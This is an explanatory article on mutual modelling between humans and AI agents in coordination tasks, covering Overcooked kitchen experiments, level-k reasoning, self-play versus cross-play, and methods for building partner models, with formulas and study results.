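# Mutual modelling between humans and AI agents in coordination tasks

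## What it means for a person and an AI agent to model each other

In mutual modelling, two parties who have to act together each form a picture of the other and use it to choose their next move. Psychologists and education researchers first studied this between people. It now also applies to people who work alongside AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. The person and the program each have to allow for what the other will do.

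*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which a human cook and an AI cook share one kitchen and one score. Between them, the cooks must put three onions in a pot, fetch a dish, take the soup out and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. They cannot talk to each other, and in one layout neither can serve a soup alone.

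Now cut the game down to a single choice, which both cooks make at the same moment: fill the pot, or serve. The team's points are then:

| | AI fills the pot | AI serves |
|---|---|---|
| Human fills the pot | 0 | 20 |
| Human serves | 20 | 0 |

Suppose the human thinks the AI will fill the pot with probability p. Serving then earns 20p points on average, and filling the pot earns 20(1 − p), so the human should serve if p is above one half and fill the pot if it is below. No amount of skill with onions settles the matter. The AI faces the same sum with the roles swapped, so a good value for p depends on what the AI predicts about the human, which depends in turn on what the human is likely to predict about the AI. (Researchers count the steps of this regress as orders of reasoning.)

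Two cells of the table have a payoff of 20, and both are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. In a third equilibrium, both cooks choose by tossing a fair coin, but the average payoff is only 10. Having two good equilibria creates a coordination problem, a task with several good joint solutions that fails if the parties choose parts of different ones, as when both cooks arrive at the pot holding onions. A convention, which is an arbitrary but shared rule such as "the cook on the left fills the pot", would solve it. So would a focal point, a solution that both cooks pick because it stands out.

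Adapting more to a partner doesn't necessarily improve coordination, because the partner may be adapting too. If two cooks have both just filled the pot and each switches to serving to make room for the other, they both end up serving, and next time they may both switch back. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies a kitchen where the team must settle on one of three salads without communicating, and points out that such two-way adjustment can oscillate or drift without reaching a shared solution. To avoid this, a cook has to recognise what the partner is doing now and predict how they will react.

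Assuming that the partner will play well doesn't solve the problem either. This assumption is safe in a purely competitive game, because an opponent's mistake can only help. Carroll and colleagues give a small example in which an AI plans for a guaranteed 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative version, the AI chooses the branch worth 8 points, but the human makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the lowest possible score.

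### Partner models and where the idea comes from

A partner model is whatever an agent or person uses to predict a partner's choices. The number p is a crude partner model. Others range from a fixed guess ("people always go for the onions first") to a detailed account of somebody's beliefs and goals. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) describes a view from research on conversation that people start with a global model, based on past partners who seemed similar and on early cues, and build a model of the particular individual when doing so is worth the effort.

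Theory of mind is the more specific ability to predict others by attributing beliefs, goals and knowledge to them. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because it yields predictions about behaviour. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched short videotapes of a man trying to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she understood that the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. But they conceded that this first experiment could not rule out two other explanations. Sarah might have been completing a sequence she knew from her own life, or picking what she would have done in his place. The same doubt applies to almost any claim that a program "understands"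 its partner.

In mutual modelling, two parties each hold a partner model of the other, which includes the other's model of them. Jacq, Johal and colleagues (2016) credit the term to Pierre Dillenbourg, who worked on how students learn together with computers, in *Cognitive Architecture for Mutual Modelling*. In *The Symmetry of Partner Modelling*, Dillenbourg, Lemaignan and colleagues write M(A, B, X) for A's model of B with respect to X. In the kitchen, M(human, AI, job) is the human's idea of which job the AI will take, and M(human, AI, M(AI, human, job)) is the human's idea of which job the AI predicts the human will take.

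Dillenbourg and colleagues also re-examined five experiments on human teams to see whether the accuracy of two partners' models of each other was related. In four of them, the better A's model of B was, the better B's model of A was too. Randomly paired strangers have no reason to be equally perceptive, so the result suggests that much of the accuracy comes from their interaction, though individual talent may still play a part. It is less clear whether this holds when one partner is a program, which may learn very little from the interaction.

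Roboticists took up the idea because a robot that misjudges how it comes across can confuse people. Jacq and colleagues designed an architecture for a robot that children teach to write. If the robot points at an object and the child looks at the robot's hand instead, the software should lower its estimate of the probability that the child understood the gesture, and the robot can then point again with more exaggeration. This requires the robot to model how the child sees it. Their paper describes the design but does not report a test of how well it works.

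In human-computer interaction, mutual modelling is usually called "mutual theory of mind". *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) traces it to work by Wang and Goel, in which a person and an AI each hold a theory of the other's mind and revise it based on the other's feedback. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) explains that "mutual" means the person partly understands what the AI knows about them, the AI represents how the person sees it, and both can update their models as they interact.

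Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) question this vocabulary in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*. They argue that people attribute mental states to the AI that it doesn't have, whereas the AI builds a statistical model of human behaviour. The term "partner model" leaves that dispute open because it covers any basis for prediction, whether or not a mind is involved.

### Predicting a partner, understanding one, and scoring well

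Predicting what a partner will do next, understanding why, and getting a good joint score can each occur without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

Predicting what a person will do is different from understanding what they want or believe. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, and a human who dislikes onions and only picks up tomatoes. The AI cook in the example added onions anyway, and the mixed soups were worth nothing. A program could predict every one of that person's steps towards the tomatoes and still ruin the soup if it didn't represent the purpose of those steps. Yin and colleagues cite tests in which the language model GPT-4 answered about 90% of questions about people's mental states correctly, but only about 50% of questions about what those people would do next. GPT-4 is an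 old model by now, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show that a system can be right about someone's beliefs and still wrong about what they will do.

Predicting a partner better usually raises the score, but the benefit depends on how the agent uses the prediction. Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing with each other, trained a program to imitate them, and then trained an AI cook with the imitator as its partner. Sixty people each played with either this cook or one of two others that had only played with programs like themselves. The cook trained with the imitator scored higher than both others in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the rest. The researchers also gave the imitator to a planning program, which computed near-optimal moves on the assumption that the imitator was exactly right. The planner did well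 when it had an exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when it used the imitator to play with a slightly different simulated human.

The joint score is the least informative of the three about whether anyone is cooperating. In the payoff table, a cook that always fills the pot will earn the full 20 points every round once the human has learned to serve, even though the human has done all the modelling and adapting.

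In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired students in a cooking game with four AI agents designed to work with unfamiliar partners. They counted useful handovers, such as one cook putting an onion on the counter and the other picking it up and cooking it. In a kitchen where either cook could make soup alone, the agents left 70% to 98% of the humans' attempted handovers unanswered. Where soup required handovers, they left about 40% unanswered. One agent and its human partners averaged 76 points in the first kitchen, with fewer than two useful handovers per game, and 57 points in the second, with more than eleven. Across teams, scores correlated strongly with useful handovers where cooperation was necessary (0.81) but only weakly where it was optional (0.19).

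Carroll and colleagues observed people adapting to AI cooks that had trained only with other AI cooks. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the AI cooks tended to keep going round in one direction, colliding with people until the human gave way. In a cramped kitchen, they carried soup along one fixed path even when somebody was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. The researchers label these informal observations speculation, but such adaptation would explain why the AI cooks did less badly with real people than with simulated ones.

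Conversation with a language model may be just as lopsided. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI model. Their accuracy rose by 16 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B and by 24 with the stronger GPT-4o. After allowing for each person's skill at working with AI and each question's difficulty, the researchers found almost no remaining tendency for particular people to do better on particular questions. This tendency should have been stronger if person and model were adapting to each other, so Riedl and Weidmann suggest that only the human was adapting. The inference is indirect, and both models are well behind today's, so the study would be worth repeating with newer ones.

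Modelling can also be one-sided in the other direction. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of systems that adjust over time, finds that adaptation is mostly one-way and lists eight works in which the system adapts to the person, for example by learning from a user's edits.

### Two kinds of AI partner

Most of the AI cooks above were trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent has a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action, and training adjusts the policy over many games so that it earns more reward. The agent can form a model of its partner without being told anything about them. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) rewarded an AI cook only for soup, and afterwards could read from the network's memory how fast its current partner was at each job. These readings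 were much less accurate when the cook could not decide which job the partner did.

What such an agent learns depends heavily on whom it trains with, and the cheapest partner is a copy of itself. Its self-play score is what it earns when paired with copies of itself. Its cross-play score is what it earns with independently made partners. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the standard definition for two players. Let A = (A₁, A₂) and B = (B₁, B₂) be two separately trained pairs, with one policy for each seat, and let J be the expected total reward. Then:

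SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

The kitchen table shows how these formulas work. In pair A, the cook in seat 1 has learned to fill the pot and the cook in seat 2 to serve. Pair B has learned the reverse. Both pairs score 20 in self-play, which is the maximum. If they swap partners, one new team has two pot-fillers and the other has two servers, so the cross-play score is 0. The difference between average self-play and average cross-play scores measures how far agents rely on private conventions. Real conventions can be stranger. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the card game Hanabi that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

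Zero-shot coordination means doing well with a partner one has never met or trained with. Researchers often test it by pairing agents that are independent only in a weak sense, because they come from running the same code from different random starting points. To check whether this inflates the agents' scores, Wolski and colleagues varied details of the code as well. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within one version of the code and 4.85 between versions, so the shortcut seems fair, at least for the one game and the one training method they tried. That method, Other-Play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, alters self-play so that agents can't rely on arbitrary choices between equivalent moves. These results don't show how well the agents would do with a person.

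The other kind of partner is the LLM agent, a large language model that takes actions over several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A kitchen agent may have had no contact with humans before the test, but a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and it can use whatever its partner has done or told it in the current session. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a person and an LLM agent work in a shared space in real time. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, they note that people in such a setting infer intentions from each other's actions as well as words. Self-play and cross-play also apply to LLM agents, because two copies of one model may share habits that a person, or another company's model, does not have.

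The kitchen example raises two questions. The first is whether a person and an AI agent can coordinate when each has to predict a partner who is also predicting them and may reason quite differently. The second is whether good behaviour by each agent carries over to the group. Filling the pot is half of a good solution, but if both cooks do only that, they make no soup. Safety and ethics could work similarly. Agents that each follow their developer's rules when tested alone might still fall short of collective alignment, which means meeting the same standard in what they produce together.

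## How many steps each side reasons about the other

Two players could in principle keep predicting each other's predictions forever, but real players stop after a step or two. Economists describe where they stop with level-k theory, which classifies players by their order of reasoning. An order-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks at random or takes whatever option stands out. An order-1 player assumes that everyone else is order 0 and makes the best reply to that. An order-2 player assumes that everyone else is order 1, and so on. Every player above order 0 therefore believes they are reasoning exactly one step further than everyone else, which can't be true of two players at once.

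### The guessing game

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked people in groups of 15 to 18 to each choose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won 20 Deutschmarks, then about $13. Each group played four rounds and saw the results after every round.

A player who guesses at random will pick 50 on average. An order-1 player expects an average of 50 and answers 33. An order-2 player expects 33 and answers 22. An order-n player answers 50 × (2/3)ⁿ, which gives 50, 33, 22, 15, 10 and so on down towards 0. Zero is the only Nash equilibrium, because if the highest number picked is above zero, two thirds of the average must be lower, and whoever picked that number would have a better chance with a smaller one.

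The 67 people who played this version averaged 36.73 in the first round, and none of them chose 0. Nearly half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. Two thirds of 36.73 is about 24.5, so the best guess was close to that of an order-2 player, and the equilibrium guess of 0 would have lost.

Guesses fell in later rounds, but Nagel found little sign that people were reasoning more deeply. When depth was measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth throughout. People were taking about as many steps as before, but from a lower starting point.

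Level-k players have an odd blind spot, because they think everyone else is at the same order. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let an order-k player expect a mixture of all the lower orders. The shares follow a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A τ of about 1.5 fits results from many games. It makes 22% of players order 0, 33% order 1 and 25% order 2. An order-2 player knows the relative sizes of the two lower groups but overlooks everyone else, and so expects 40% order 0 and 60% order 1. That implies an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and an answer of 26.7 instead of 22.2.

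The average depth of reasoning, τ, varies a lot between groups. Camerer and colleagues estimate it at about 1 for a group of chief executives, 3 for one group of Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists, so an AI agent that has to match human depth has no single number to aim for.

### Two agents and two lanes

Being one step out matters little in the guessing game, where neighbouring orders give similar answers, but in a coordination problem neighbouring orders can give opposite answers. Suppose two agents are driving towards each other and must take different lanes, and both default to lane A. An order-0 agent takes A. An order-1 agent expects its partner to take A, so it takes B. An order-2 agent expects its partner to take B, so it takes A.

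| | Order 0 (takes A) | Order 1 (takes B) | Order 2 (takes A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order 0 (takes A)** | collide | pass | collide |
| **Order 1 (takes B)** | pass | collide | pass |
| **Order 2 (takes A)** | collide | pass | collide |

Agents whose orders differ by one pass each other safely. Agents of equal order collide because they make the same prediction and therefore the same move. An order-2 agent collides with an order-0 agent because it expects a partner that reasons more deeply. Deeper reasoning is therefore not always better, since an order-1 agent that passes an order-0 partner safely would collide with it if it reasoned one step further.

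Differences in reasoning depth can even help a group. Camerer and colleagues discuss a game in which many players decide simultaneously, without communicating, whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter still tends to track the room available. In the cognitive hierarchy model, this happens because deeper reasoners fill the gaps they expect shallower ones to leave. If every player assumes that all the others reason exactly one step less, players who reason an odd number of steps make the opposite choice from those who reason an even number, as in the lanes.

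Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, turned this into a design for AI agents. Let Q be the total future reward that the team can expect, with later rewards counting for less. In a situation s, an order-0 agent ignores its partner and picks the action a with the highest Q:

π⁽⁰⁾(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

An agent of order k, for k of 1 or more, first predicts its partner's move b⁽ᵏ⁾ by working out what an order-(k − 1) agent would do in the partner's place. It then makes the best reply:

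b⁽ᵏ⁾ = π⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(s), computed from the partner's side

π⁽ᵏ⁾(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, b⁽ᵏ⁾, a)

Mu and colleagues stop at order 2, citing evidence that people rarely go further.

They used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to build agents with fixed orders and tested them on four tasks. The simplest was a repeated version of the lane problem. Two agents choose A or B at the same time, and each earns 5 points if the choices differ and nothing if they match. Each agent can earn at most 75 points over the 15 rounds. Every game starts just after a round in which both made the same choice.

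When the agents could see only their partner's last move, pairs whose orders differed by one scored 75 and all other pairs scored 0. Two order-0 agents both switch after a failure and keep switching at the same time. Two order-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay put. Choosing at random would have earned an average of 37.5 points. When agents could see a running count of their partner's past choices, the pairs that had scored 0 did slightly better, averaging between 0 and 22.

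Two of the other tasks required each agent to reach its own goal on a small grid without blocking the other. The fourth was to deliver a soup in an Overcooked kitchen that the researchers had made symmetrical, so that the agents could not use the layout to decide who should do what. In these tasks, pairs with adjacent orders finished quickly, while most other pairs ran out of time or nearly did.

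### An agent that estimates its partner's order

No fixed order suits every partner, so Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's order during play. It simulates partners of orders 0, 1 and 2 to get three predictions of the real partner's next move. The agent picks one prediction, responds to it, and then checks which of the three were right.

They tried two ways of picking a simulation. Follow-the-Leader uses whichever simulation has made the fewest mistakes so far. Hedge gives each simulation a weight, multiplies that weight by e⁻¹ (about 0.37) after every mistake, and picks one at random, with higher-weighted ones more likely.

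The table gives average results over 30 runs. Higher is better for points, and lower is better for steps.

| Task | Fixed orders, adjacent | Fixed orders, mismatched | Hedge agent with a fixed-order partner | Two Follow-the-Leader agents | Two Hedge agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choice, last move visible (points, maximum 75) | 75 | 0 | 70–73 | 0 | 68 |
| First grid (steps, limit 30) | 6 | 23–30 | 6–8 | 21 | 8 |
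| Second, narrower grid (steps, limit 30) | 7–8 | 30 | 8–10 | 27 | 9 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 44–51 | 84–100 | 46–58 | 51 | 51 |

With fixed-order partners, Follow-the-Leader did slightly better than Hedge. In the repeated choice, it scored 75 with partners of order 0 or 2 and 70 with partners of order 1, where it lost a single round. This fits an agent that first guesses its partner is order 0 and so replies as an order-1 agent would. If the partner is also order 1, it fails once and then corrects itself.

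Follow-the-Leader agents model a fixed partner well. Two of them together, however, scored nothing because they kept making the same wrong prediction about each other. After a failed round, each guesses that the other is order 0 and will switch, so both stay. Each then has evidence that the other is the kind of agent that stays, so both switch. By then, all three simulations have made one mistake each, and the cycle starts again. Two Hedge agents escape the cycle because their random draws eventually lead them to choose differently, and once they have coordinated they tend to stay coordinated.

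Matching orders matters less when there is more than one good reply to a partner's move, or when agents choose less consistently. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the repeated choice, still paying 5 points whenever the choices differed, and raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Mismatched pairs then averaged between 35 and 66 points, and adjacent pairs between 47 and 74. In one version, an order-1 agent with an order-2 partner did worse than four of the five mismatched pairings. Random choice would earn 50 here, so careful prediction could add much less. Because the researchers changed both things at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

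The Overcooked experiments also included two partners that were not language models, a simple planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The adaptive agent mostly classed both as order 0. When every type of agent played with every other, the adaptive agents took 48 or 49 steps on average and the fixed-order agents took 56 to 65. But the reinforcement-learning agent also took 49 without estimating any partner's order, so the Overcooked results support the method less strongly than the repeated-choice results do.

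Agents can also adapt to a partner without estimating its order of reasoning. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) built an Overcooked agent that infers what its partner intends to do, such as fetch an onion, and then selects a policy trained for partners of that kind.

Mu and colleagues' experiments had no human partners. A person would probably be harder to classify than a fixed-order program, because people can change their reasoning depth partway through and may be trying to work out the AI's order at the same time. Two Follow-the-Leader agents show what can happen when both sides try to work out each other's order.

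### Measuring how deep a player reasons

An agent that wants to match its partner's depth usually has to infer it from behaviour, and behaviour can be ambiguous. In the lane problem, orders 0 and 2 both take lane A, and no amount of watching that one choice will tell them apart. (If the partner is only ever going to take lane A, this does no harm. It matters when the agent has to predict the same partner in a different situation.)

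Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that a negotiation game from earlier research on language models cannot distinguish order 0 from order 2, because a player claims the same items at both orders and the remaining items at order 1. They designed games in which each order leads to a different move. In one, players request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus of 24 for asking exactly 2 less than their opponent. A player at order 0 asks for 70, at order 1 for 68, at order 2 for 66, and so on.

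They tested four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, at reasoning depths of up to ten steps. When a description told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned, the model reasoned to within one level of the right depth in more than 80% of trials, for every model and game. The models nearly always worked out each best reply correctly, and their mistakes came from taking too many or too few steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, tended to stop one step short.

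The models did much worse in most games when they had to infer the opponent's depth of reasoning from 30 past moves. They chose the exact right move in 81% to 91% of trials in the request game, but in only 10% to 18% in an auction and under 3% in a bargaining game. An AI agent isn't told how deeply a human partner reasons, so this test is closer to what it faces than one where the depth is given. In the lane problem, misjudging the partner's depth by one level is enough to cause a crash.

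In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared 2,099 LLM agents with 251 people in two competitive games against computer algorithms, although they told the people that their opponents were human.

In the first game, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. Participants played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that tracked their choices and accounted for what they would expect it to do.

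To infer how deeply each group reasoned, the researchers fitted several mathematical models to its choices and compared how well each predicted choices left out of the fit. The order-0 model repeats whatever has paid off. The order-1 model, called fictitious play, tracks how often the employer inspects. The order-2 model, influence play, also considers how the employer will react to the employee's own last move. If P is the employee's estimate of the probability that the employer won't inspect, the order-2 model updates it after each round by

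Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + η·δᴾ + κ·δ^Q

Here δ^P is the gap between what the employer just did and what the employee expected, and δ^Q is the gap between what the employee just did and what the employer presumably expected. The fitted weights η and κ set how much each gap counts. When κ is zero, the formula reduces to fictitious play.

Influence play was the best-fitting model for both people and GPT-5, whose earnings did not differ significantly. GPT-4.1 reached the same standard only when the prompt told it to predict the employer's move before choosing; without that instruction it almost never worked and earned far less. Influence play is at best a partial description of GPT-5's behaviour, because simulations from the fitted model reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and what it earned, but not how often it switched between working and shirking.

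The second game was rock-paper-scissors, played for 40 rounds against each of three algorithms, of order 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. People did somewhat worse as their opponents reasoned more deeply, while GPT-5 did better. In a model that tracks beliefs about the opponent's level, GPT-5 usually appeared to settle one step above each opponent, while people did so reliably only against order 0. That analysis left out the 45% of rounds in which no belief clearly dominated. Players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher.

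The comparison favoured the LLM agents, which saw a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit. People had to remember those rounds and choose within three or four seconds. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so the results probably understate what current systems can do.

Still, the ability to track an opponent in these games doesn't show an ability to coordinate with people. A rock-paper-scissors player benefits from being hard to predict, whereas a driver looking for a free lane wants to be predictable. The algorithms also followed fixed rules, so a player could stay one step ahead without the opponent reasoning about the player in return. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor the usual ways of adding reasoning reliably help.

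An agent can also look strategic without reasoning about anyone else. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), groups of 50 GPT-5 agents decided whether to join a shared project whose cost changed each round. Each participant gained more when more agents joined. In equilibrium, the decision depends only on the current cost, so the order of the costs should not matter.

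In the version of Liu and colleagues' experiment where agents depended heavily on each other, three rounds of history cut the gap between actual and equilibrium participation from 11.1 agents to 5.6 when costs rose steadily, but only from 18.7 to 14.2 when costs jumped up and down in narrowing swings. Liu and colleagues think the agents were extending trends instead of reasoning about each other. That may be right, but distance from equilibrium is a doubtful measure of depth of reasoning, because the people in Nagel's classroom who best understood the others were also far from equilibrium.

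Smaller models may not adjust their depth of reasoning. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested the older Qwen 2.5 family in a game where players repeatedly contribute to a common pot. People's contributions decline over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. Teo argues that each model has a fixed depth that depends on its size. This doesn't fit GPT-5's play in rock-paper-scissors, so it may only be true of weaker models.

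Teo also cites an earlier comparison in which leading models played guessing games like Nagel's and answered about 18, while people answer about 37. An answer of 18 would be good if everyone else guessed 27. Among people who average 37, the winning number is about 25, so the models reasoned too many steps ahead to do well against them.

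## How an AI agent builds a model of a person

The adaptive agents in the previous section had to recognise only three kinds of partner, all simple reasoners. People also have habits and preferences, react slowly and make mistakes. An agent that works with people must either get information about these traits or act without it.

### Self-play, with no human model

An agent trained by self-play needs only the rules of the task and a reward, so the resulting policy contains no information about people. The policy works as long as the partner does roughly what the agent would have done in the same position.

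Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from their Overcooked game. One soup is ready, and another pot still needs an onion. The layout makes the human quicker at filling pots and the AI quicker at delivering, so the best plan is for the human to fetch an onion while the AI delivers the soup. But the human is standing next to the dishes and will probably pick one up. An AI that expects the human to follow the best plan goes to its own dishes anyway, and nobody fills the pot.

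Researchers still use these kitchens as a standard test. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained self-play agents in the kitchens from ten random starting points. In the kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone, the agents averaged 200 points with copies of themselves and 10 with agents from the other runs. Self-play evidently doesn't prepare an agent to work even with others trained the same way, let alone with people.

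### Imitating recorded play

A human proxy is a program that imitates people. Carroll and colleagues gave their AI cook one as a practice partner. To build it, they recorded about 16 games in each kitchen and used behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict how likely a person is to choose each possible action, given a description of the current situation. The six actions were moving in one of four directions, waiting, and using whatever was in front of the cook.

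They split the recordings in half and built a proxy from each half. They trained an AI cook with the first proxy and used the second as an unfamiliar partner in the tests. When paired with the second proxy, self-play agents scored far lower than they had with copies of themselves, and struggled to match even a simple imitation agent. The cook trained with the first proxy did much better.

A low score might only have meant that the stand-in played badly. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another agent directly with the stand-in to see how high a well-prepared partner could score, and the self-play agents scored well below that too. The self-play agents also did worse in later games with sixty real people, but the differences were smaller.

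Proxies often fail in situations that the recordings don't cover. Some of Carroll and colleagues' proxies kept walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck proxy move at random. In two of the five kitchens, the proxies played significantly worse than people. The method also needs new recordings for each kitchen.

Training an imitator on better recordings doesn't necessarily help. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Each player controls the speed of one of them, earns a bonus for crossing first and loses heavily in a collision. The researchers trained several imitators on records of 3,456 encounters. In games between programs, the imitator that had learned only from the smoothest crossings scored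 lower than those that had learned from a wider range. They think this is because it never learned to recover from a bad start.

### Training with many kinds of partner

Developers can train an agent without recording people by pairing it with a population of artificial partners, in the hope that some resemble the people it will meet. How well this works depends on how much the partners differ. Carroll and colleagues tried population-based training, which repeatedly pairs up agents and replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. The resulting agents also struggled with the human stand-in, perhaps because this kind of selection leaves a population of agents that behave similarly.

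Later methods deliberately vary the agent's training partners. Fictitious Co-Play keeps copies of partners from several stages of their training, so the agent also trains with less skilled ones. GAMMA trains a network on recorded games between agents and uses it to generate new partners. The table shows how these methods compare with self-play and with state blocking, Kang and colleagues' method. The first number in each cell is the average self-play score, and the second is the average cross-play score with agents from other runs of the same method.

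| Method | Ring-shaped kitchen | Cramped kitchen | Kitchen with a long central counter | Neither cook can finish alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 158 / 32 | 200 / 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 103 / 107 | 128 / 140 |
| GAMMA | 143 / 142 | 181 / 182 | 66 / 74 | 108 / 129 |
| State blocking | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 246 / 168 | 193 / 160 |

Fictitious Co-Play and GAMMA nearly close the gap between the two scores, but partly because they score less with their own copies. State blocking mostly avoids this loss. It creates varied partners by penalising them for coming near a chosen state of the game. With one blocked state s̃, the partner's reward is

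R − α / (‖s − s̃‖ + ε)

where R is the ordinary reward, ‖s − s̃‖ is the distance between the current state s and the blocked one, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that has to keep away from the usual route to the dishes learns to take another one. The main agent practises half the time with such partners and half with copies of itself. As training goes on, the method blocks essential states less often, because an agent learns little from a partner that can't pick up a plate.

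In the kitchen with the long counter, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 when Kang and colleagues removed the blocked partners, but only to 142 when they removed the component that predicts the partner's next action. Most of the benefit seems to come from training with varied partners, and comparatively little from explicit prediction.

Forty people also played one-minute games without knowing which method had produced their partner. State blocking earned the highest scores in all five kitchens, with the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth teamwork. This is good evidence that the method also works with human partners. However, the comparison may slightly overstate its advantage, since the researchers tuned its settings for each task and ran the rival methods from their published code. A minute is also too short to show much about what happens as both partners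 adapt.

### Recognising a strategy during play

An agent that has practised with many kinds of partner still has to respond to the one it is playing with. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with an explicit model of the partner's strategy. One neural network compresses a stretch of recorded play between artificial agents into a short list of numbers, and a second network uses the list to predict what the player does next. Similar ways of playing get similar numbers, so the researchers could group the lists into clusters, treat each cluster as a strategy, and train an AI cook to respond to each one.

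During a game, the system predicts the partner's next action under each of K strategies, then compares the predictions with what the partner actually does. If strategy c has weight w_c and prediction error ℓ_c, the update has two steps:

w̃_c ∝ w_c · exp(−η·ℓ_c)

new w_c = (1 − α)·w̃_c + α/K

The first step is the Hedge rule from the previous section, with η setting how much an error counts. The second shares out a small fraction α of the total weight equally, so that no strategy's weight can fall close to zero. (This α has nothing to do with the penalty in state blocking.)

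The second step matters when people change their approach. Suppose there are two strategies, each wrong prediction multiplies a strategy's weight by e⁻¹, and the partner switches from one strategy to the other after 20 steps. Under Hedge, the old strategy would have to make 21 wrong predictions before the new one had the higher weight. With sharing and α at 0.05, three are enough. Li and colleagues saw the same effect when they swapped an artificial partner for another halfway through a game. The version without sharing kept responding as if it still had the old partner and scored lower in the second half.

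Li and colleagues also recruited 119 people online to play a four-minute game with each of three agents. The adaptive agent earned significantly higher team scores than the other two, a GAMMA agent and one trained on a population in the ordinary way. But it did badly in a kitchen where the two cooks had to divide the work. With unfamiliar artificial partners there, it scored between 34 and 57 points depending on the population, while the ordinarily trained agent scored between 50 and 79. The researchers think many of the adaptive agent's practice partners were too unskilled for the team to earn much, which left little to learn from. They also concede that the agent can only handle strategies similar to those in its training data.

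### Giving artificial partners human limits

The partners in these populations vary, but not necessarily in the ways people do. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) base their partners' differences on research into human reactions. They use a version of the game Lunar Lander in which one player fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters. On average, each simulated partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then must wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before acting again. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt.

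To test how closely these partners resembled people, the researchers had 20 people play alone and compared 22 features of their play with the agents'. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, the limited agents 1.62 times and ordinary agents 6.12 times. On a combined measure of distance, the limited agents were 4.1 from the human players and the ordinary agents 7.4, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.2 apart. The limits bring the agents closer to people but leave a clear gap; for example, the limited agents corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, while people took 286.

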